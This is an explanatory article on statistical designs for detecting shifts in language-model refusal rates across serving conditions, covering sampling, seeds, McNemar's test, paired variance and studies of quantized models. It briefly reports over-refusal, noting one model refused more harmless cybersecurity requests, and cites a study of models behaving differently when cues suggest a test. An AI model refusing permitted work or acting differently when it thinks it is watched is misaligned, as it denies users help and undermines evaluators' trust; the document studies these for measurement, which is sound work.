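# Comparing refusal rates across serving conditions with matched prompts and shared seeds: test designs and statistical power

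## Refusal rates, serving conditions and sampling seeds

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The refusal rate is the share of prompts, or of answers, that a tester labels as refusals. Developers usually measure it on one machine with one setup. Once in service, the same model may run at lower numerical precision to save memory, on other chips, or with dozens of requests at the same time. Each complete setup (precision, batch size, software, hardware and decoding settings) is a serving condition, and a refusal rate measured under one condition may not hold under another. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, argued that safety evaluations usually treat the setup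 as background, but that it is a variable testers should either test or explicitly rule out.

If we send prompts under two serving conditions and count the refusals, the counts may differ for reasons other than the conditions. The biggest of these is chance, because the model picks each word partly at random.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token, or chunk of text, at a time. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters or three quarters of a word. Raschka (2026) illustrates the process with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Software first converts the prompt into a list of numbers, one per token. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random using those probabilities, appends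 it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Most draws for this prompt would give "Berlin". But after "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and a random number determines which one is chosen.

Whether a model refuses also depends on random sampling. Suppose that after some borderline request the model gives a probability of 0.6 to an apologetic opening and 0.4 to a helpful one. The opening often determines whether the full response is a refusal, because every later token depends on the text so far. If it does here, a user who sends the request ten times can expect about six refusals, with no change to the model or the machine.

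Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance there is. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico describes it as a number that reshapes the probability distribution before sampling. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature below 1 widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. In the borderline example, the apologetic opening has probability 0.6 and the helpful opening 0.4 at temperature 1. The probability of the apologetic opening rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.88 at 0.2. If the helpful opening had been the more likely one, lowering the temperature would have made refusal rarer. Changing the temperature can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the prompts.

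At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token at each step. This method, called greedy decoding, removes the random draw, and in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same answer. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, says that a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output, but Anthropic warns users of its programming library that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Anthropic's warning better matches practice, because small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

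Above temperature 0, a tester can still try to control chance through the seed. A computer's random number generator is a fixed procedure that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. One way to pick a token is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the token whose segment contains the random number. If the apologetic opening covers 0 to 0.6 and the helpful one covers the rest, 0.37 selects a refusal and 0.81 selects help. Serving programs use various methods, but all of them turn random numbers and probabilities into a token. A shared seed is the same starting value used in both conditions, intended to give both the same random numbers.

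Serving programs handle seeds differently. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, sets the seed to 0 when the user gives none. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, this keeps results consistent between runs even above temperature 0, so a tester who wants new random answers has to change the seed. vLLM promises reproducibility only on the same hardware and the same version of the program. SGLang, another serving program, accepts a separate seed for each request, a feature that LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced alongside other tools for repeatable output. Hosted services offer less reproducibility, and OpenAI describes the output of its seed parameter as only "(mostly) deterministic". In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that the parameter is deprecated in the older of the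 company's two interfaces and missing from the newer one.

### What can differ between two conditions

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) sort methods for speeding up a model into three groups. The first leaves the computed function unchanged, and the second changes the procedure but provably keeps the same probability distribution over answers, so both are lossless in theory. The third is lossy because it changes the distribution, even if only slightly.

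Most everyday serving changes are lossless in this sense. One example is a change in batch size, the number of requests that the processor, usually a GPU, handles together. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave the batch while others are still running, so a request's neighbours keep changing. New hardware carries out the same formula with different circuits, and a new software version may compute the same sums in a different order. Speculative decoding uses a small, fast draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks. In its strict form, a rejection rule keeps the distribution exactly that of the large model, but a looser form called typical acceptance relaxes the check for speed (Kadadekar, 2026, *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*). A feature's name is therefore not enough to tell whether it is lossless.

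Watermarking is a less obvious way for serving conditions to differ. Anthropic's watermark leaves a detectable pattern in text by changing only the source of the random numbers used in sampling. A secret key and the few preceding words determine each draw, replacing an ordinary random number generator. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from three older models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carried the watermark by November 3, 2026. Answers collected from one of those models before and after the rollout may therefore have been sampled with different sources of random numbers.

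Quantization is the main lossy change. It rounds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that they can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Lowering cache precision does the same to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Changing the temperature also belongs here because it deliberately alters the output distribution.

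The API provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can change any of these things at once. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 on its own service and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and sells a fast mode with up to two and a half times the output speed. Customers see the speed and the price, but seldom the batch size or the precision. Even settings they specify may not take effect. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Sonnet 5 sets the temperature, while the reseller OpenRouter says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore the setting. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, used to drop an explicit temperature of 0 when it called Claude, so the service used its default near 1. A tester using Agno would have reported greedy decoding but measured random sampling. Testers cannot freely vary the temperature of some of the strongest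 models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they turn reasoning off, an option GPT-6 Astra lacks. Clean comparisons of temperature therefore need other models, in practice mostly ones whose weights a tester can download and run.

A change that is "lossless on paper" is guaranteed to be lossless only in exact arithmetic. Real systems round, and Kübler and colleagues observe that even at temperature zero, the same model can give different responses depending on the hardware, the software framework and even the batch that a request lands in. The classification predicts which changes should be harmless, but it does not replace measurement.

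### What counts as a refusal, and who decides

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. In partial compliance, the model gives only some of the help requested, for example by explaining how a lock works but not how to pick it, or by starting to answer and breaking off. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A higher refusal rate is desirable only when the prompts are harmful, so a single rate for a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts is hard to interpret. Both rates can rise together. Anthropic reported that, on cybersecurity test cases for its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also over-refused more.

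On a hosted service, some refusals come from systems other than the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of refusal: a classifier, which is a separate program that monitors the answer as it streams, may stop it; an input check may reject the request with an error code; or the model itself may decline in ordinary text. If the classifier stops an answer midway, the remaining fragment could be mistaken for partial compliance. The same page recommends that developers automatically retry refused requests on another Claude model. This is sensible in a product but would invalidate a test, because the answer then comes from different weights. Testers have to turn off such fallbacks and record classifier refusals separately from the model's own.

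Testers label answers in three ways. The fastest is to search for text patterns such as "I can't help with", which is consistent but misses unusually worded refusals and wrongly flags answers that apologise and then comply. A judge model, a second language model that reads the prompt and the answer, handles varied wording better. Human labelling is the slowest. Kadadekar's batching studies used text patterns for the large screens (one had 127,224 records), a judge model for a study of batch composition, and a human reader for disputed cases. The judge model received only the prompt and the answer, so information about the serving condition could not bias its labels. Every method makes mistakes, and some apparent changes in refusal are changes in phrasing that were mislabelled. Most tests also require a yes-or-no label, so testers must decide, preferably before seeing the results, whether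 partial compliance counts as refusal.

### Small shifts and the vocabulary of testing

The shift, written δ, is the net difference between two refusal rates. Even a shift of one percentage point can matter at high volume. If a service receives a million requests a day that it ought to refuse, and its refusal rate on them falls from 95% to 94%, the number of harmful answers rises from 50,000 to 60,000 a day, an increase of a fifth. This estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble real traffic, and many test sets consist of prompts that are far more borderline than what users send. At low volume the same shift may not matter. Kadadekar acknowledges that the small effects his study of batch composition could not rule out would matter only in very high-volume or highly sensitive deployments.

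Testers use standard statistical tests to tell a real shift from chance. The null hypothesis is that the two conditions have the same underlying refusal rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, a fair coin tossed twenty times gives fifteen or more heads, or five or fewer, in about 4% of runs, so a run with fifteen heads has a p-value of about 0.04. This is not the probability that the coin is fair. Testers customarily reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, and so accept a false alarm in one out of twenty tests where nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues use this threshold but remark that it has no deeper meaning. They test only for losses of accuracy, whereas a shift in refusals can do harm in either direction, so the natural test for refusals is two-sided, as in the coin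 example.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In Kadadekar's work on speculative decoding, for example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused in 83.9% of 700 answers to harmful requests, with a 95% interval from 80.9% to 86.4%. The interval is more than five points wide, so a one-point shift would fall well within it. It is also too narrow to describe the refusal rate for harmful requests in general, because the 700 answers came from only 100 prompts, each run seven times at temperature zero with slightly different settings. A sample of 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about seven points either way.

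Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a stated size when one exists. Testers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing a real shift of that size one time in five. A test with low power usually finds no shift, even when one exists.

### What to hold fixed

To attribute a difference between two refusal rates to the serving condition, a tester must use the same weights in both conditions, or weights derived from the same original if quantization has rounded them. Both conditions must also have the same length limit, labelling method, decoding settings (except any under test) and full prompt text, including any hidden instructions the provider adds.

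Sampling randomness is harder to control. Kadadekar's batching studies used greedy decoding, on the reasoning that without random draws, any change in an answer must come from the serving condition. That reasoning is sound, but the results then apply to temperature zero, and many users receive sampled answers. The serving condition can also change without anyone changing a setting. On a hosted service, batch size varies with load, as Willison (2025) pointed out in a summary of work by Thinking Machines Lab, so two identical requests may run under different conditions.

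Testers can use four main designs. With separate samples, they draw a new set of prompts for each condition and compare the two refusal rates. With one answer per prompt, they send the same (matched) prompts under both conditions and count the flips, or prompts whose label changes. With many averaged answers, they sample each prompt repeatedly under both conditions and compare the average refusal rates prompt by prompt. With shared random numbers, they use the same random draws for each token under both conditions, so two answers diverge only where the token probabilities differ.

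## Separate samples or the same prompts: the two-proportion test and McNemar's test

A tester who compares separate samples needs only the number of prompts and the number of refusals under each condition. Suppose that a model refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts under condition A and 890 of another 1,000 under condition B, a shift of one percentage point. The two-proportion test compares this shift with its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of prompts, the standard error is

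SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

Each term is the variance (the squared standard error) of one refusal rate, and the variances add because the samples are independent. Here the standard error is 1.37 points. Dividing the shift by it gives *z* = 0.73, which is below the 1.96 required by a two-sided test at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.47, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to +3.7 points, so B might refuse somewhat more often than A or a good deal less often.

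### Where separate samples are the right choice

For some comparisons, separate samples are the best design available. A provider that wants to measure refusals in live traffic can route a random half of incoming requests to a new setup, but each request is then answered under only one condition. Replaying the requests later under the other condition may be impossible, because privacy rules can forbid storing them, and in a long conversation the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. The routing has to be random. If the new setup handled only requests made at night, a difference in refusals might reflect what people ask at night rather than the setup.

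The two-proportion test also works on published totals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that an analyst can compare two models whose scores were reported separately, even if each answered a different random subset of the questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which introduces a software library of that name, similarly compares nine models using one published table of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions. After a correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas treats three as an upper bound because the nine models answered the same questions, and an analyst with the answers to each question could have run a more sensitive test.

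*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses school exams to explain the extra sensitivity. If student A scores 50% on this year's exam and student B scores 60% on last year's, B may simply have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, that explanation is ruled out, so the same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better.

### The paired variance

Now let the 1,000 prompts be the same under both conditions. The totals of 900 and 890 leave open what happened to each prompt, so the tester cross-tabulates the labels:

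| | Refusal under B | No refusal under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal under A | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| No refusal under A | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Thirty prompts flipped: the model refused 20 of them only under A and 10 only under B. Give each prompt a score *D*, which is +1 if the model refuses it only under A, −1 if only under B, and 0 if the labels agree. The average of *D* is the shift, δ = 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The square of *D* is 1 for every flip and 0 for every other prompt, so its average is the flip rate, ψ = 0.03. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which for *D* is ψ − δ². Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*:

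Var(δ̂) = (ψ − δ²)/*n*,

where the hat marks an estimate. In the example the standard error is √(0.0299/1,000), or 0.55 points instead of 1.37, and *z* rises from 0.73 to 1.83. The confidence interval shrinks to between −0.1 and +2.1 points. The refusal totals have not changed at all.

The gain comes from the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the two-proportion formula leaves out the last term. For refusal labels, the covariance is the share of prompts refused under both conditions minus the product of the two refusal rates, or 0.88 − 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.079. The two separate variances are 0.0900 and 0.0979. Subtracting twice 0.079 from their sum leaves 0.0299, which equals ψ − δ². If the two labels on a prompt were independent, we would expect 188 flips instead of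 30, and both formulas would give the same variance. With separate samples, it would take about 6,300 prompts per condition to match the precision of these 1,000.

Labels agree so often because prompts differ in how likely the model is to refuse them. Under almost any setup, a model refuses a request for nerve-gas instructions and answers a request for a pancake recipe. Miller splits each score into the question's average over many answers and a random remainder that belongs to the particular answer. Two models (or two serving conditions) that draw their answers independently share only the first part, so matching removes only the noise from the choice of prompts. If every prompt had the same 90% chance of refusal each time the model answered, about 180 of 1,000 prompts would flip between two runs of a single condition, and matching would gain nothing. A tester can reduce the noise from individual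 answers by averaging many answers per prompt or by sharing random numbers.

Miller expects scores to correlate even across unrelated models and so recommends paired analysis wherever practical. When the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation, which is 0.84 in the refusal example. (Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and reports a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) The same approach works for graded scores. The tester takes the difference on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error, as described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

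The benefit of matching prompts can be lost in the analysis. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source testing program, reports a standard error for each model on each task. Kübler and colleagues warn that combining two of these errors as if the runs were independent overstates the uncertainty. At an accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%, which they regard as typical for compressed models, the combined standard error is about 2.2 times too large, so real losses in accuracy can be mistaken for chance.

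The paired formula still assumes that the prompts are independent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examined whether cues that suggest a test or real use change how models behave, using 399 prompts in English and five Indic languages. The six language versions of a request are not independent, so the study grouped the answers to each original prompt when it estimated effects across languages. Ignoring such groups can understate the standard error. Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's score on one reading test, which had many questions per passage, was three times the naive one. Refusal sets built from templates, with one harmful request in twenty wordings, have the same problem.

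### Why only the flips count

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for matched yes-or-no data in 1947. Call the number of flips in one direction *b* (here 20) and in the other *c* (here 10). Under the null hypothesis δ is zero, so the variance of the estimated shift is simply ψ/*n*. Dividing the estimated shift, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, by the square root of that variance gives

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 10/√30 = 1.83.

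The number of prompts cancels out of the formula, so the 970 prompts on which the conditions agree do not affect the result. A prompt that the model refuses under both conditions adds one to each condition's refusal total and so cannot favour either condition. If the refusal rates are equal, flips in the two directions are equally likely.

Suppose the tester adds 9,000 friendly greetings that the model answers under both conditions. The flips remain 20 and 10, and McNemar's *z* remains 1.83. The estimated shift falls from 1 point to 0.1 point because it is now a share of 10,000 prompts. The two-proportion *z* would fall from 0.73 to 0.25, even though prompts with matching labels provide no evidence about which condition refuses more. A tester can therefore leave out prompts that rarely flip and lose little power, as long as the resulting refusal rates are not treated as rates for the original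 set.

Researchers already use McNemar's test on refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* applied it to pairs of cues and used an extension called Cochran's Q to compare all five cues at once. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image changes refusals in models that accept images, prints both flip counts for every comparison. The exact p-value depends only on these two counts, so readers can recompute every test. The study also gives a confidence interval for each difference, using a method suited to matched proportions. The interval indicates the size of the shift, which a p-value alone does not.

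### Exact, approximate and one-sided versions

The *z* formula approximates the distribution of the flips with a bell curve. The exact version treats each flip as the toss of a fair coin. Thirty tosses give 20 or more heads with probability 0.049, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.099, compared with 0.068 from the bell curve. Both are above 5%, but in other data sets a gap this wide could change whether the result is significant.

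Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test is meant to raise false alarms at most 5% of the time, but it raised them only 2% of the time on average, which reduced its power. The bell-curve version's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, reaching 5.4% at worst. The false-alarm rate of a compromise called the mid-p test never exceeded 5%, and the test had almost as much power as the bell-curve version. Its p-value is the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. For 20 flips against 10, that probability is 0.028, so the mid-p value is 0.071.

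Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test or the bell-curve version with a continuity correction, which imitates it. But *The Uncontrolled Variable* uses the exact test, as do Kübler and colleagues, and the evalci library uses it below 25 flips and the continuity correction from 25 up. With thousands of flips, the choice makes almost no difference. But a change of batch size may flip only a handful of refusals, and then the choice of test can determine whether the result is significant. If five prompts flip, all in the same direction, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.0625, so the exact test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with so few flips. The mid-p value is 0.031. For small counts, the mid-p test seems the better default, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the flips. A tester who needs a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate still has a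 reason to prefer the exact test.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters more. In the example, the exact p-value is 0.099 with two sides and 0.049 with one, so the same thirty flips are significant at the 5% level only in the one-sided test. A one-sided test is legitimate if the tester named the direction in advance and would treat a shift the other way as no shift. A team meets this condition if it uses only harmful prompts and will block a new setup solely for refusing fewer of them, but not if it would also investigate a rise in refusals. Someone who chooses the direction after seeing the totals has a false-alarm rate of about 10%, even if they report a 5% threshold.

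### Kübler and colleagues' test for degraded models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon presented their version at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They label benchmark answers as correct or incorrect rather than labeling refusals, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no label. Their test is one-sided because they look only for losses in the optimized model. This makes it more sensitive, and they note that a two-sided version is straightforward.

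Their central quantity is the conditional degradation probability, *q*, which is the chance that an item flips from correct to incorrect, given that it flips. The net loss is δ = ψ(2*q* − 1), so the optimized model is worse exactly when *q* exceeds one half. The p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses. If we count lost refusals as degradations in the 1,000-prompt example, the estimate of *q* is 20/30, or 0.67, and the net loss is 0.03 × (2 × 0.67 − 1) ≈ 0.01, which matches the one-point shift.

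Most evaluations consist of several tasks, as a refusal test may consist of several kinds of harm. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine them:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all tasks and treats them as one data set. It has the most power when the damage is spread evenly, and regrouping the tasks does not change the result.
- The max drop test computes a *z* for each task, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value in simulated data without any loss. It works best when only one task has suffered.
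- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each task and adds up their logarithms. If no task has become worse, −2 times that sum follows a known distribution. Its power lies between that of the other two.

In simulations with 1 to 20 tasks, each test's false-alarm rate stayed at or below about 5%. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could in theory produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. The pooled test can also miss changes in refusals. If a new setup refuses fewer weapons questions and more medical ones, the flips cancel in the sum.

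The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. The baseline ran at 16-bit precision on eight H100 GPUs. The table gives a selection of the results, where a negative loss is a gain. Its last two rows are from the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 20,282 items.

| Change to the baseline | Correct to incorrect | Incorrect to correct | Flip rate | Net loss (points) | Pooled one-sided p |
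|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.40% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Older A100 GPUs | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit integer weights | 577 | 549 | 4.45% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit floating-point model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
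| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 70B: 8-bit weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.18% | 0.61 | 0.000013 |
| 70B: 8-bit cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The theoretically lossless changes, which also included a different serving program, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items. In each case the flips in the two directions nearly balanced, and no test showed a significant loss. The 8-bit cache lowered the small model's score by 0.79 points. Compared with using the totals alone, pairing reduces the standard error of that difference from about 0.44 points to 0.19 and raises *z* from about 1.8 to above 4. A 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points under vLLM but far fewer in a spot check with another program, which suggests a software fault.

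Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can confidently attribute drops of as little as 0.3% to real degradation. This overstates the evidence for their smallest case, the 8-bit cache on the 70B model, where the p-values were 0.025 in the pooled test, 0.046 in the max drop test and 0.076 by Fisher's method. A two-sided pooled test would give 0.0502. With 17 comparisons in the table and three p-values for each, an occasional borderline result would be unsurprising even if nothing had changed. The evidence for the 0.61-point loss in the row above is much stronger.

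The results for the small model with 8-bit integer weights show why the method of pooling matters. Over all items there were 577 losses and 549 gains, a difference that chance could easily explain. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, there were 17 losses and 4 gains, and both the max drop test and Fisher's method gave p-values near 0.013. Similarly, a refusal test that reports only the pooled result could miss a loss confined to one kind of harm.

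### Flip rate or net shift

The test was partly a reply to earlier work that judged compressed models by their flips. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization schemes with 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. They argued that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so testers should measure its distance from the original as well as its ability. The distances they proposed included the flip rate and KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of token probabilities differ.

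They also explained why the flips nearly balance. An answer tends to flip when the model gives its two best options similar probabilities, and the gap between those probabilities is smaller on average for wrong answers than for right ones. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. One 4-bit scheme accordingly changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. Many of the changed wrong answers became other wrong answers, but enough became right to offset the right answers that were lost. Refusal flips may balance for a simpler reason. If about as many prompts are just barely refused as just barely answered, small disturbances that favor neither outcome will flip similar numbers each way.

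Kübler and colleagues object first that flips have no natural null hypothesis. Rerunning the same model with the same command flipped 1.3% of the items, so a flip rate above zero proves nothing, and no theory predicts how high a harmless one may be. If the two accuracies are equal, by contrast, *q* is exactly one half. They also show that similar flip rates can go with opposite verdicts. The FP8 model flipped 8.71% of the items and lost no accuracy; the 8-bit cache flipped 9.03% and lost 0.79 points. A cut-off of 5% would condemn both. It would also pass the 8-bit 70B model, which flipped only 4.18% of the items but was clearly worse. (The cut-offs of 5% for flips and 2% for accuracy come from descriptive remarks by Dutta and colleagues, who had not proposed them as decision rules.)

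Kübler and colleagues have the better argument about whether a model has become less accurate. Dutta and colleagues also asked whether users would notice a difference, but their evidence for that is suggestive but thin. When GPT-4 judged 80 two-turn conversations, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.4 to about 7.0 under 4-bit quantization. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, one by 0.35, and Dutta and colleagues attributed those rises to noise in the judging. Noise of that size could also account for much of the fall. They concede that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm.

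A better reason to look at flips is that shifts in opposite directions within different groups can cancel out in the total. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score, but for particular social groups, bias worsened by as much as 18.6% or improved by as much as 14.1%. Some of the labels are doubtful, since Hua and colleagues found their automatic classifier imprecise on two of the four sets with free-text answers. The pattern does not conflict with Kübler and colleagues' argument, because a change for one group is itself a net shift, and a tester can apply a paired test to it. A high flip rate with no overall shift is a reason to break the results down by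 category, with a correction for the number of categories.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends reporting both numbers. He collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records of individual answers. The median flip rate was 12%, more than five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but some answers had flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, which had 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right, so about a third changed in total. McNemar's p-value was correctly 1.0, because the changes were equal in both directions. Singh adds that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, which requires a separate test with a margin fixed in advance.

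The flip rate, ψ, is also the main term in the paired variance, so more flips around the same net shift make that shift harder to detect. In the 1,000-prompt example, 55 flips one way and 45 the other would produce the same one-point shift as 20 and 10, but *z* would be 1.0 instead of 1.83. KL divergence cannot replace the counts of flips in each direction. Dutta and colleagues found that it follows the flip rate closely, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that it tracks how much two models disagree, not in which direction.

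Flips in opposite directions may leave the refusal rate unchanged but still have important consequences. Suppose a new setup answers ten requests about explosives that the old one refused, and refuses ten about lock-picking that the old one answered. McNemar's test correctly detects no shift in the rate, but few safety teams would call the two setups equivalent. No formula weighs one flip against another, so someone has to read the prompts whose outcomes flipped.

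## Averaging many random answers to each prompt

A flip can happen by chance, whatever the serving condition. If a model refuses a borderline request 60% of the time, two random answers to it will get different labels 48% of the time, even on the same machine. A single answer is therefore a noisy estimate of a prompt's refusal probability under a given condition. Drawing several independent answers to every prompt under both conditions and comparing the averages reduces this noise. The answers must come from different seeds, so a tester who uses vLLM has to override its fixed default seed.

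### The variance of an averaged comparison

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model refuses prompt *i* under condition A, and *p*′ᵢ the probability under condition B. The difference Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*′ᵢ is the effect of the change on that prompt, and the shift δ is the average of Δᵢ over all prompts. The tester draws *K* answers to each of *n* prompts under each condition. For every prompt, the tester subtracts the share of refusals under B from the share under A, and then averages the *n* differences. The variance of the result is

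Var(δ̂) = [ Var(Δᵢ) + E( *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *p*′ᵢ(1 − *p*′ᵢ) )/*K* ] / *n*.

Var(Δᵢ) measures how much the effect differs from prompt to prompt, and E is the average over prompts. A yes-or-no draw with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2 and zero at *p* = 0 or 1, so prompts that the model always or never refuses add nothing to the second term. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second. When *K* = 1, the bracket equals ψ − δ², the paired variance for one answer per prompt.

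In an example with 400 prompts, the new condition lowers the refusal probability of 40 borderline prompts from 50% to 40%. The model always refuses or always answers each of the other 360 under both conditions, so the overall refusal rate falls by one percentage point. Var(Δᵢ) is the average squared effect minus the square of the average effect, or 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. The second term, before division by *K*, is 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.24) = 0.049, more than fifty times as large.

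With one answer per prompt, the standard error is √(0.0499/400), or 1.12 points, and *z* is about 0.9. A typical run would show 12 flips one way and 8 the other. With ten answers per prompt, the standard error falls to √(0.0058/400), or 0.38 points, and *z* rises to about 2.6. These are expected values, so any one test will be above or below them. Going from one answer to ten raises the chance of a significant result at the 5% level from about 15% to about 75%.

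The formula assumes that the random draws under A are independent of those under B. Sharing random numbers between the conditions can reduce the second term without extra answers.

### Miller's case for resampling

Miller recommended averaging to AI testers in 2024 and showed that its benefit is limited. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance of a single answer around its question's average is 1/6. A second answer per question cuts the total variance of the model's score by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises testers to increase *K*, the number of answers per question, until the single-answer variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance between questions.

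For a paired comparison on 198 questions, Miller calculates that averaging ten answers to each question instead of using one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He repeats an error from his pairing example, using a variance of 1/9 for the question-level differences when his stated assumptions give 1/12. With the correct variance, the minimum falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so averaging helps slightly more than he reported.

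Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise with less compute, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1. In his example with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and in a second example it also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. The same rounding can distort a comparison of refusals. A prompt whose refusal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 would show no change under greedy decoding, while a prompt that moves from 0.55 to 0.45 would go from always refused to never refused.

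His other suggestion removes the answer noise completely. In a multiple-choice test where the first token is the answer, a tester can use that token's probability as the score instead of sampling. This seldom works for refusals. A tester can look up the probability of an apologetic opening, but some answers apologise and then comply, and a model that reasons first may write several paragraphs before it declines.

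### Prediction noise and data noise

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta measured how large the two terms are in practice, which Miller had not done, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the answer term prediction noise and the question term data noise. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same saved model and were tested on 500 programming tasks, the ratio was about a sixth. In that case, averaging 36 answers to each task would let a tester detect differences about a quarter as large as with one answer.

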